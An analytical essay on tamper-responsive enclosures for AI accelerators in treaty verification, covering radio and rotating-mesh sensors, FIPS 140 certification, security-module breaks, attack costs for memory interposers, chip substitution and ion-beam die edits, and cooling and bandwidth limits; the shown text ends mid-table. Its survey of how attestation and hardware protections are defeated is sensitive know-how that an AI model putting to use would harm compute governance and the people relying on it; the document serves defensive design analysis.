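A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is difficult for a complete server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, propose monitoring the space inside a metal case instead. One antenna transmits a signal and another receives it. The signal bounces off surfaces inside the case, so moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the received signal. The system compares each reading with one taken when the machine was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

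The team used a robot to insert metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. The team then tested the system in a working Dell server with its fans running and its processor alternating between idle and full load. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep. Laboratory equipment detected it at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

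Those figures leave out many of the 170 positions where a needle could enter, because the long test excluded areas that the antennas covered poorly. If every excluded position counted as a miss, the laboratory equipment's detection rate would fall from at least 97% to about 67%. Extra antennas could cover more of the case. The radio is also less sensitive close to the walls, so the underside of a circuit board mounted near the bottom might remain exposed.

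The false-alarm rate during the ten days was zero only because the team set the threshold above the largest difference it had recorded in the untouched server. The test shows that a single threshold can separate most intrusions from normal operation over that period, but not how often the alarm would go off in the following year. Ten days on one server is far too short a test for a fleet that needs decades between false alarms. The team also did not test the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping.

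The prototype was also slow, though the team had not optimised it for speed. Each reading took about 250 milliseconds with the laboratory equipment and about 700 with the cheap radios. The team averaged ten readings to reduce noise, so a complete average took about 2.5 or 7 seconds, thousands of times longer than the millisecond response that Petrie and Aarne expect from active sensing.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) examines some weaknesses of the original system, which used a 7 GHz range of frequencies. A range that wide could interfere with other radio services and break the rules on spectrum use. In a desktop computer, it detected a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep at all 250 positions tested, while a 20 MHz range missed 77% of the needles.

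To improve the narrow version, the researchers added a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch individually. They could then tune the reflections inside the case so that a moving fan had less effect on the signal. The table gives the results with random and tuned reflector settings. "Old threshold" means the alarm threshold they chose while the fan was off.

| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold | False alarms per reading | Needles missed |
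|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Old | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Old | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Old | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning helped, but a skilled intruder would still have had roughly a one-in-five chance of choosing a position where the sensor missed the needle, even without knowing which positions were weak. At one independent reading a second, the 2.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. Resetting the threshold eliminated false alarms in the test, but this result again comes from a short measurement of one machine.

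Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues dispute this, arguing that an attacker might learn how the signal changes from a copy of the machine and then transmit a signal that hides the change. The objection is particularly strong for accelerators, since the operator may own thousands of nearly identical ones.

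Random, secret reflector settings make such a signal harder to prepare. They reduced the share of hidden intrusions that the system missed to below 10% in the most favourable frequency ranges. The researchers calculated this from recorded measurements instead of transmitting a false signal in real time. They tested the random settings and the fan tuning separately and left combining them to future work.

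Petrie and Aarne point out that tests of the radio prototype they cite used only metallic probes, which are easy to detect because metal reflects radio waves strongly. Staat and colleagues acknowledge that other materials need careful study, and that the next step is for independent attackers who know the design to try to defeat it. For now, radio sensing looks more useful as a second layer to detect someone opening a server than as the only defence against a state.

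### A mesh that moves

Götte and Scheuermann make a coarse, cheap mesh harder to attack by spinning it. The computer stays still while a cage of ordinary circuit boards rotates around it. The cage carries its own monitoring circuit and an accelerometer, which measures the outward acceleration from the rotation. If someone slows the cage down, the acceleration falls and the module erases its secrets.

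At 1,000 revolutions a minute, a sensor 10 cm from the axis undergoes about 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Nobody could work on the spinning cage by hand, so an attacker would need a machine to do it. Halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect. A very gradual slowdown is harder to recognise because the sensor's readings drift over time.

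The researchers showed that the prototype could transfer power and communicate between its fixed and rotating parts, and they tested an automotive accelerometer as its brake sensor. They conclude that the prototype already offers a useful level of security. The smallest hole the module can detect still depends on its mesh, but rotation makes gaps in the mesh harder to exploit. The shaft is the weak spot because the mesh moves slowly there and the prototype has an opening. A production version would need extra protection at the shaft.

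They argue that the false-alarm rate would be low because even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake produced a ground acceleration of only about 0.3 times gravity, and an impact strong enough to imitate braking would probably wreck the module anyway. This is a good reason to expect few false alarms from vibration, but worn bearings, dust and failed power supplies could still stop the cage, and every stop looks like an attack unless the operator has arranged it in advance.

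The motor also needs more backup power than a stationary mesh. It would draw an estimated 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for about ten hours, and a two-day delivery would take five to ten such batteries. However, an authorised technician can stop the cage, repair the computer and start it again, which is impossible with a module encased in resin. Gaps in the cage also let air through. The design was meant for general-purpose servers, and an accelerator board would need a larger cage. At 30 cm from the axis, the same rotation speed would produce an acceleration of more than 300 times gravity, so the cage would have to be stronger or spin more slowly.

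### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 has four levels, and laboratories licensed by the US government test devices against them. From level 3 upwards, a device should detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its keys. At level 4, it should also respond to abnormal conditions, such as a temperature outside its permitted range. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4.

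Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, the top two levels, under earlier versions of the standard, and says experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. Immler and colleagues found, however, that the HP module held certificates at both levels, and the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version erased its keys when the temperature went out of range. Its 1 mm mesh therefore earned the same top rating as IBM's much finer one. A certificate sets a minimum, so two products with the same certificate can differ greatly in how well they would resist attack by a laboratory.

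Critics of FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard in force until 2019, also complained that it did not cover software flaws or some kinds of side-channel analysis, and that it was aimed at outdated technology. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, refers to international standards instead. Both versions concern protecting keys, so even a level 4 certificate would not show that an enclosure could ruin an accelerator before an attacker disconnected the destructive mechanism.

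Certification at the top level is rare. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices that had it, and many customers evidently manage with a lower level. Amazon's key-management module was certified at level 3, with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. That may be adequate inside a guarded building whose owner wants to protect the keys.

### The record of security modules and payment terminals

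Attackers could cut through the metal cases of the first bank modules. Manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a maintenance engineer could disable these on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products sealed their core components in hard resin. Anderson considers the resin inadequate against a competent attacker who has even a short time alone with the device.

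IBM's early answer was to embed fine wire in the resin. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov physically defeated this approach too, although on a cheaper product, the Vasco Digipass 270, a small device for authenticating bank customers. He exposed its live, battery-powered chip despite the wires meant to protect it.

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They did get in through the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send it a series of permitted commands that made it reveal keys or customers' PINs. Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor, but they don't say whether the hardware or the software failed.

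Other high-end modules have failed in software. Mike Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch found code in a Chrysalis-ITS module that allowed an outsider to authorise the export of live keys. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download every secret it held. No mesh would have detected either attack, because neither required opening the device.

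These cases are evidence for the physical protection of the best modules, but they also show the risk of putting more software inside an enclosure. The 4758 had a formally verified operating system, yet flaws in the application running on it still deprived customers of the benefit. A guarantee processor that accepts new rules and communicates with thousands of other devices would have far more software to get right than a module that checks PINs.

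Payment terminals have a much worse record against physical attack. They often have covers that work on the same principle as the meshes in security modules, but the terminals have to be cheap enough for every shop to buy. Staat and colleagues recount that in 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson used needle probes to defeat the tamper protection of two terminals, and could extract card details and PINs without setting off the alarms.

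Chips with their own sensors have failed in a similar way. Smartcard makers began putting a protective mesh on the chip's surface in 1995. Anderson says such a mesh is straightforward to defeat with a focused ion beam if the chip has no power, and other researchers later bypassed chips' tamper detection by attacking from the back. A designer of an accelerator enclosure would need to find any times when its sensors have no power, and any surfaces they don't cover, before the operator does.

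### What "not publicly broken" proves

Staat and colleagues knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art security module, and Petrie and Aarne say the same of the four level 4 devices. This is evidence about attackers who publish, such as university researchers, who gain a reputation by breaking a famous product. Anderson's group had several years, relevant expertise and samples to practise on, and its failure suggests that a good mesh can stop a capable team with a limited budget.

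The absence of public reports that anyone has opened a module is very weak evidence that states can't. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a university team can open it, and that a successful team would publish 90% of the time. Hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 9%. If the same person starts at 50% for a state, and thinks a successful state would let this become public 1% of the time, hearing nothing reduces the estimate only to 49.7%.

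Manufacturers keep their designs secret partly to slow attackers down, but this also keeps out academics, whose failed attempts to break in would be informative. An operator with thousands of enclosures can take some apart and learn the design anyway. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited, and calls for more research before anyone relies on it for AI hardware.

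The track record of security modules in banks is hard to apply to AI accelerators, because a bank restricts access to the room, reports suspicious faults and does not offer spare modules to a laboratory. An operator under a treaty could let attackers into the room, hide suspicious faults and give a laboratory spare modules to study.

Red-teaming a finished design would provide better evidence. If a red team attacked 20 enclosures and the sensors caught every attempt, the team's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them caught. The testers could put cheap dummy boards inside instead of accelerators, so most of the expense would be the enclosures and the team's time. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods the team had tried.

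## What it costs to defeat the protection

An operator who gets past an enclosure's sensors still has to read a key, replace a component or alter a circuit to gain anything. Published prices for these steps range from less than 50 euros to about $1 million. These prices come from work on hardware without a tamper-responsive enclosure, so they reflect either the cost of an attack today or the cost that would remain after an attacker had opened an enclosure.

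### Devices on exposed memory links

A server's CPU keeps its working data on memory modules that plug into motherboard slots. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or change the traffic between the CPU and memory. Confidential computing encrypts this traffic, which should make a recording useless. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that got past the encryption: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail.

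The interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM's cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It is also more intrusive than WireTap, which only observes data passively. Intel explains that Battering RAM let the researchers both read and write protected memory. WireTap's builders used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports. They extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

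Those two attacks applied to an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledged in a 2025 security announcement, titled *TEE.fail*, that the third attack reaches newer processors with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who developed it, also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors in their paper of the same name (2026). They note that earlier work put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons, which they consider within a hobbyist's reach.

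Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack" but adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system. That would hinder a thief who sneaks into a data centre, but not the operator, who installed the operating system.

Chuang and colleagues could use a key from a fully up-to-date Intel machine to sign reports on behalf of software that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits inside the chip's package, where there is no slot for an interposer, but they did not have to break the GPU. The attack on the neighbouring CPU was enough to mislead anyone who relied on the report. A treaty that relied on today's attestation alone would be vulnerable to the same attack.

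Neither AMD nor Intel regards this as a product failure, because both exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how its current CPUs encrypt memory. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

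Some users have responded by checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or by accepting reports only from listed CPUs in secure locations. These checks are sensible for a cloud customer but useless when the data centre's owner is the suspect. An enclosure around the CPU and its memory would close this route, but one around only the accelerator would leave the memory slots exposed.

### Replacing a component on the board

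Chip substitution means removing a genuine security component and fitting a counterfeit or altered one. Jonathan H. of the enclosure maker TamperSec considers this simpler than reading a key from the accelerator's die, and much simpler than editing the die. It uses ordinary circuit-board repair tools. Nobody appears to have published a price, a success rate or a demonstration on an AI accelerator, so any figure is a guess, but a few hundred dollars of skilled labour per board seems plausible.

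The operator's gain from a counterfeit component depends on where firmware is checked. If a separate component on the board decides whether firmware is genuine, a counterfeit could approve firmware that the manufacturer never signed. It would achieve less on a chip that repeats the check on its own die, as Hopper and Blackwell do according to NVIDIA's white paper. A counterfeit also lacks the genuine component's secret key, so a designer can have the die require proof of that key before starting. The operator would then have to bear the cost of opening a chip to extract the key.

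Substitution deserves more study because it could be the cheapest way to alter many accelerators. Repair shops already replace components in large numbers.

### Reading a key from the silicon

To reach a key inside a chip, an attacker usually removes the package, which engineers call decapping, and then probes the exposed silicon. The least expensive attacks destroy the chip, according to *Intel SGX Explained*, a 2016 study that *TEE Chip Attacks* quotes at length. These attacks only require images of each layer of the circuit, so an attacker who wants only the key does not have to keep the chip working.

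*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller that the company had invited hackers to attack. The attack used a focused ion beam (FIB) as a microscope to read secrets from a type of permanent memory that its supplier had advertised as virtually impossible to read. The paper estimates the cost at "a few k$ of FIB time" and concludes that attackers can and will extract any secret in on-chip memory.

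The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The RP2350 uses a 40-nanometre process, far coarser than an accelerator's, and its makers stored the secret unencrypted. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting it, which would force an attacker to find the decryption key among millions of logic gates. They also suggest scattering the secret across the memory so that reading it takes longer.

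Scattering adds work on every chip the attacker targets, but a decryption key in the wiring is the same in every copy of the design, so the attacker has to find it only once. *TEE Chip Attacks* reports that Intel's patents describe a hardwired key with this drawback.

A physically unclonable function avoids storing the key permanently, but the chip still has to hold the key in working memory while using it, and laser probing can read data from a working chip. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) puts the full set of tools at around $1 million and a simpler setup at about $100,000. Automated measurements of a practice device took between several hours and a few days, and the paper describes this step as presumably the most expensive part of the attack. Attacking later copies of the same chip should therefore cost less.

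An attacker can also rent the equipment. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) estimates that reading the key of a protected cipher on a chip whose layout the attacker does not know would take 24 hours at $300 an hour, or $7,200. The cost rises in proportion to the number of registers, the small stores that hold data during a calculation. An accelerator has very many registers, so searching one without knowing its layout would cost much more, but an operator with plenty of spare accelerators could use them to learn the layout in advance.

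Both laser studies attacked the chip through its back. Manufacturers increasingly mount chips face down, which leaves the back accessible, and one of the chips in the 2021 study needed no preparation. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) found no effective countermeasure against probing from that side.

The processor in a modern phone may be the better comparison for an accelerator. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, found that attacks requiring an opened chip had worked against simpler systems but, judging by public information, had seen limited use against phone processors. It also warns that opening the package can destroy the chip. However, little is public about what state laboratories can do, and a state could destroy a few dozen chips while learning how to carry out the attack.

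### Editing the die

Altering the accelerator's circuits is the hardest attack, because the chip has to work afterwards. Cutting a connection with a focused ion beam (FIB) might remove a licence check while leaving everything else intact.

Jonathan H. estimated in 2025 that a single modification would probably cost less than $1,000. He found that some university laboratories rent out a focused ion beam (FIB) machine for $100 to $350 an hour, and he said the edit should take less than an hour after about a day of preparation. The arithmetic is reasonable, since it leaves at least $650 for the day's labour. But he based the time estimate on Zonenberg and colleagues' work on the RP2350, in which they read a memory and destroyed the chip. When a questioner raised the difference between reading a memory and modifying a chip, he accepted it and replied that the same machine does both jobs.

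Editing an accelerator with a focused ion beam (FIB) may succeed less often than using one to read a memory. Someone who reads a memory can tolerate damage to the surrounding circuits, but an edited accelerator has to run at full speed for weeks. FIBs are also easier to hire than to use. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) reports that universities rent them out from $50, but warns that using one takes a lot of training and expertise. In that paper, Sergei Skorobogatov expected that even reaching the data lines of a medical chip would be a challenge, although its 250-nanometre features are far larger than an accelerator's.

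Other estimates are much higher. The survey of attacks on phones puts ion-beam attacks at more than $100,000. *TEE Chip Attacks* estimates about $1 million, based on the price of a machine and a guess at an expert team's wages. It calls this figure speculation, and its author knew of no report of a chip attack that included the cost.

These figures could both be right because they cover different costs. The $1 million is a guess at the cost of the first successful attack, including equipment and expertise. The $1,000 is a guess at the cost of one more modification by people who already know what to change and have a machine available. A state that bought a $1 million machine and ran it continuously for five years would pay about $23 an hour for it, before wages and maintenance.

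*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that the features of an advanced chip are too small for most focused ion beams to edit. Jonathan H. disagrees, saying that gallium beams can edit features down to about 7 nanometres, and that helium beams, which cost three to five times as much, can reach 1 or 2 nanometres.

Part of the disagreement comes from the names of the processes. "3 nanometre" is a marketing term, and *TEE Chip Attacks* cites an industry projection that puts the most tightly packed wires on such a chip 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre. A 7-nanometre beam is narrower than that, but nobody appears to have shown publicly whether it can cut one wire in an accelerator without damaging its neighbours.

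Jonathan H. would also attack the chip from the back, where he says almost no current chip has wiring or protection. Chip makers are starting to move power wiring to the back, a change known as backside power delivery, so an attacker would have to get through wiring that the chip needs to run. He expected this to make the attack harder within two to six years, but it would not protect accelerators already in use.

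However, *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that manufacturers have automated many repetitive jobs that once needed intensively trained experts. With more programmable software, technicians could run standard routines after brief training. Sample preparation and imaging are easier to standardise than edits to a secret circuit, but an operator who wanted thousands of identical edits would have a strong reason to try to automate them.

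Jonathan H. said in 2025 that a fuller study, matching costs to particular attacks, would follow within a few months, but it does not appear to be public. Until someone edits modern accelerators and reports how many survive, $1,000 is best treated as a low estimate of the cost of labour and machine time.

### Who could afford these attacks

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers: companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. In this scheme, physical attacks are realistic only for the upper two. The 2025 attacks make the distinction between the first two tiers less clear, because a company that wanted to falsify its reports could easily afford a $1,000 interposer and would already have the access and the technicians. Fear of discovery would be the deterrent. The distinction between the second tier and states is also less clear, since a few days on a FIB at a commercial laboratory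 cost less than one accelerator. States would still have the advantage in people, practice and secrecy, especially if commercial laboratories asked customers why they wanted to open a restricted chip.

Ansari's claim that editing and probing "do not scale", even for states, is about money. *TEE Chip Attacks* similarly holds that chips are protected by economics rather than physics, and that designers should make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it. Testing this requires a way to add up the costs.

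### A cost model

Suppose an attacker wants N working chips and a fraction s of its attempts succeed. It needs N/s attempts, each costing c in labour and machine time. The failures ruin N(1/s − 1) chips, each worth V. Learning the attack and buying equipment costs a fixed amount F. The total is

F + (N/s)c + N(1/s − 1)V.

The inputs below are illustrative. V is $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, and c is $1,000, Jonathan H.'s figure. To free 10,000 accelerators at a success rate of 80%, an attacker would make 12,500 attempts, at a cost of $12.5 million. The 2,500 failed attempts would also ruin accelerators worth $75 million. The table, which leaves out F, shows how strongly the total depends on the success rate.

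| Success rate | Accelerators ruined | Cost of the work | Value of ruined accelerators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 100 | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| 80% | 2,500 | $12.5 million | $75 million | $87.5 million |
| 50% | 10,000 | $20 million | $300 million | $320 million |
| 10% | 90,000 | $100 million | $2.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

Except at the highest success rate, the accelerators ruined in failed attempts cost far more than the work of defeating the enclosure. This is a good argument for enclosures that disable the chip. If an enclosure only erased keys, an operator cheating openly would lose almost nothing when an attempt failed (V would be close to zero).

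The success rate also depends partly on how much the attacker practices. Raising it from 80% to 99% would save about $74 million, so the attacker could ruin more than 2,000 accelerators while practicing and still save money overall. A red team that gave up after 50 failures would therefore learn little about what a state could eventually achieve.

An enclosure also raises c, because the attacker has to open it without triggering the sensors before starting on the chip. Nobody has published a figure for that step either, and the $1,000 doesn't include it.

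Embedded security blocks would raise c, the cost per chip, much further. Suppose an attacker had to edit 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks on a die, at an hour each. One chip would take a machine 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous work. At $100 to $350 an hour, that is $500,000 to $1.75 million per chip, even if every edit succeeded. Defeating the protection on 10,000 chips in a year would take about 5,700 machines.

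An hour per edit is probably too long, because the operator would have to mount and align the chip only once. At five minutes per edit, the job would take about 17 days and cost between $42,000 and $146,000, which is still more than the price of the chip. The blocks therefore keep their advantage even if the estimate is much too high, unless they share a flaw.

### One key, 160 accelerators or 50,000

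The number of chips an operator needs depends on its aim. The next table applies the model to three aims, each with a cheap and an expensive case. The cheap case keeps the 80% success rate and $1,000 of work per attempt. The expensive case assumes a 10% success rate and $100,000 of work per attempt. Both leave out the fixed cost, which might be $1 million or considerably more.

| Aim | Chips needed | Cheap case | Expensive case |
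|---|---|---|---|
| Steal one key | 1 | $8,750 | $1.3 million |
| Remove a model's safeguards | 160 | $1.4 million | $203 million |
| Train a frontier model | 50,000 | $438 million | $63.5 billion |

**Stealing one key.** Ansari's point about scale does not apply to an operator who needs only one key. Even in the expensive case, extracting it costs very little compared with the 16,000 H100s that trained the largest Llama 3 model, which would cost $480 million at $30,000 each. If the extraction destroys the chip, the operator loses another $30,000.

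The value of an extracted key depends on the system around it. Chuang and colleagues found a blockchain network whose machines all shared a master key, and they obtained the whole network's secrets by attacking one machine. Giving every accelerator its own key would avoid this. A verifier could also tie each key to one registered device and become suspicious if one key were used to report the work of thousands of accelerators.

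Those precautions would not protect a state's model on its rival's machines, because breaking into one device that can decrypt the weights is enough to steal them. A designer could make the theft harder by splitting the model across several separately enclosed accelerators, each able to decrypt only its own part. If the thief needed keys from all 72 GPUs in a rack, the estimated cost would be $630,000 in the cheap case and about $91 million in the expensive one. But if one enclosure surrounded the whole rack, a single successful break-in might expose all the weights.

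**Removing safeguards.** The figure of 160 accelerators is closer to an upper limit than a typical value. It assumes that fine-tuning takes 1% of the original training compute, but it typically takes less, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (cited in Ansari). A job that needed 0.1% would take 16 accelerators for the same length of time.

In the cheap case, the attacker makes 200 attempts and ruins 40 accelerators. The edits occupy one machine for just over a week, and preparing the chips takes 200 person-days, which ten people could finish in a month. This is well within the means of a state and of many companies. The expensive case costs $203 million, which would rule out most companies but might not deter a state that wanted an unrestricted model badly enough. Ansari's claim is therefore weak here too. A covert operator's larger difficulty would be explaining what happened to the ruined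 chips, which number 1,440 in the expensive case.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so it is the best case for the claim that physical attacks do not scale. The claim holds in the expensive case, where defeating the protection on 50,000 accelerators would cost $63.5 billion, about 42 times as much as buying them.

In the cheap case, though, the attack would add only 29% to the chips' $1.5 billion price. The edits would take about seven machine-years, so 20 machines could finish in a little over four months. Preparation would take 62,500 working days, or roughly 280 people for a year, which is a large workshop but much smaller than some that states run. The claim therefore depends on the success rate and the work per chip, and nobody has published either for an accelerator.

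The success rate an operator needs also depends on its alternatives. If it can buy or make unprotected accelerators at the same price, that is the better choice in the model unless more than about 52% of its attacks succeed. A state with its own chip industry would probably do that, but one that depends on imports might accept a much lower success rate because it would otherwise have no unrestricted accelerators.

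Ansari's argument also covers only editing and probing, and the operator could choose a cheaper attack. If substituting a component cost $200 per board and worked 99% of the time, attacking 50,000 accelerators would cost about $25 million, including losses from failed attempts. Interposer attacks could scale just as easily. At eight accelerators per server, 16,000 accelerators would fill 2,000 servers. At WireTap's 45 minutes per server, one team could extract a key from every server in 1,500 hours, and ten teams working around the clock would need less than a week. The keys would not unlock anything, but they would be enough to defeat governance that consisted only of signed reports.

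So whether an attack scales depends mainly on the weakest route the designers left open. An enclosure that covers the whole board, component checks that start on the die, and a separate key for each device could remove the cheap routes and force an operator back to opening chips one at a time. Even then, Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run without work on individual chips.

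## Whether accelerators can be cooled, connected and repaired inside a sealed enclosure

Covering the whole board would block the cheapest attacks, but the accelerators underneath still have to run at full speed for years. They need cooling, data connections to other accelerators, and repair or replacement when they fail. All of these require openings in the enclosure, and the best enclosure size for one is often bad for another.

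### Why a bank module's design does not carry over

A bank's security module can sit in solid resin because it produces so little heat that slow conduction through the resin and case is enough to cool it. If the inside of an enclosure warmed by 1 °C for every watt given off, a 20-watt module would settle at 20 °C above its surroundings. NVIDIA's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, so in the same enclosure it would fail long before it reached 1,200 °C above its surroundings.

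Newer chips give off more heat than the B200. If 2026 GPUs draw 2,000 watts each, a rack of 72 would give off 144 kilowatts, compared with 86 kilowatts for 72 B200s. The calculations below use the B200, so a designer working with newer chips would need to increase the coolant flows and temperature differences by about two thirds.

### Four ways to let the heat out

The enclosure can pass between the chip and its cold plate, a metal block with liquid coolant running through it. The coolant then never enters the enclosure, so technicians can fix leaks without opening it, and the only openings are for power and data. But Petrie and Aarne note that the barrier between the chip and the cold plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Over a contact area of 16 square centimetres, 0.1 mm of the plastic used in ordinary flexible circuits would make the chip about 375 °C hotter. A plastic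 that conducted heat ten times as well would still add about 38 °C. A good ceramic would add less than 1 °C, but the designer would then have to build the sensing tracks into the ceramic.

Removing 1,200 watts with air that warms by 20 °C takes about 50 litres of air a second. At five metres a second, that flow requires an inlet and an outlet of about 100 square centimetres each. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio to sense changes in the foam's shape. The foam would stop a rigid needle more easily than a thin flexible probe, and it would make the fans work harder.

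Some recent hardware can still be air-cooled. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists an air-cooled server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs that is twice as tall as the liquid-cooled version. The company's 72-GPU rack is liquid-cooled.

Water piped through the enclosure wall can remove the same 1,200 watts at only 1.7 litres a minute if it warms by 10 °C. A pipe about 5 mm wide would carry that flow at an ordinary speed, but Immler and colleagues estimated that a single hole of 3 to 6 mm was enough for a useful attack on their enclosure. A rack of 72 accelerators would need a pipe about 4 cm wide. The designer therefore has to block an attacker's access through the pipe while letting water flow, perhaps with a porous layer like the foam.

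MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a metal enclosure around eight racks, with cables, water and air entering through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Coolant would fall through open air into a transparent tank, exposing any cable hidden in the pipe and breaking the electrical path through the water. Without that break, a voltage applied to the water could carry an estimated hundreds of kilobits a second out of the enclosure. The design came from a three-week study and has no prototype. It is meant to prevent data leaks and relies on guards and inspectors to keep people out.

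The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside through a metal heat exchanger at the wall. The wall would then need no opening for coolant, but the exchanger's thin metal would become part of the wall, and an attacker could try to drill through it from the outer loop. A pump inside the enclosure would also be hard to service.

The exchanger also makes the inner coolant warmer than the outer coolant, which can slow the chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that higher midday temperatures caused throughput to vary by 1–2% over the day during Meta's largest Llama 3 training run. A designer could compensate with a bigger exchanger or colder water outside. For a rack, an exchanger seems more promising than a barrier under each cold plate, since the enclosure has room for the equipment and the designer doesn't have to alter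 the chips' cooling.

### The traffic at the boundary

An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators, and 128 over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. An enclosure around the compute die alone would have to protect all three connections where they cross its boundary. If the enclosure also contains the memory, only the PCIe traffic and the traffic between accelerators cross the boundary. If it contains a whole server of eight linked GPUs, only the PCIe traffic does.

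Modern network cards can encrypt data as it passes through, and the fastest that Petrie and Aarne describe handle 100 GB/s. Encrypting all traffic on an H100's links to neighbouring GPUs would take the encryption hardware of nine such cards, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take that of 30. A Rubin GPU would need the hardware of 36 cards for its links and 220 for its memory.

The delay from encryption is easier to deal with than the volume of data. With AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, dedicated hardware can do most of the calculation before the data arrives, so it adds almost no delay. The code that proves the data is authentic can follow separately. If the hardware can't keep up, it could authenticate only randomly chosen pieces, although this would not hide the rest from someone tapping the cable.

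Some network switches add up results from several accelerators as the data passes through them. They cannot add encrypted data, so Petrie and Aarne would give each of these switches its own guarantee processor. The switch would then need physical protection too, though an enclosure around a whole rack already contains the switches that connect its GPUs.

The same traffic volumes make it hard for a network tap to record everything, so Harack and colleagues would record only what enters and leaves a pod (a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators) or the building.

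The burden also depends on what the accelerators are doing. MIRI estimates that a pod serving thousands of tokens a second per GPU needs only single-digit gigabits a second for its customers' traffic. The PCIe links of 72 H100s could carry about 74,000 gigabits a second. A state hosting a rival's model is the hardest case for physical security, but it is one of the easier cases for encryption because a very narrow connection would be enough, provided that the whole model ran inside one enclosure. Training across many enclosures needs much faster links.

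Power cables also cross the enclosure's boundary. Harack and colleagues warn that detailed readings of a GPU's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can leak data even when confidential computing is on. Filters can block most of the fast variation in power use, and MIRI expects them to be among the most expensive parts of its enclosure.

### How often something breaks

Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training on about 16,000 H100s. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance or configuration changes, and the other 419 were unexpected. The Llama paper attributes 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware issues. The suspected issues include silent data corruption, in which a machine produces wrong results without reporting an error. Petrie and Aarne quote the 78% as covering only confirmed issues.

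That gives about 327 hardware faults. Running 16,000 accelerators for 54 days amounts to 2,367 accelerator-years, so the rate is

327 / 2,367 ≈ 0.14 faults per accelerator per year.

The table scales this up and lists it alongside the heat and the data. It uses 1,200 watts per accelerator and the H100's link speeds, and assumes that the fast links between accelerators stay inside the two larger enclosures.

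| Accelerators in the enclosure | Heat to remove | Data crossing, per accelerator | Hardware faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 kW | about 1,030 GB/s | 0.14 |
| 8 | 9.6 kW | 128 GB/s | 1.1 |
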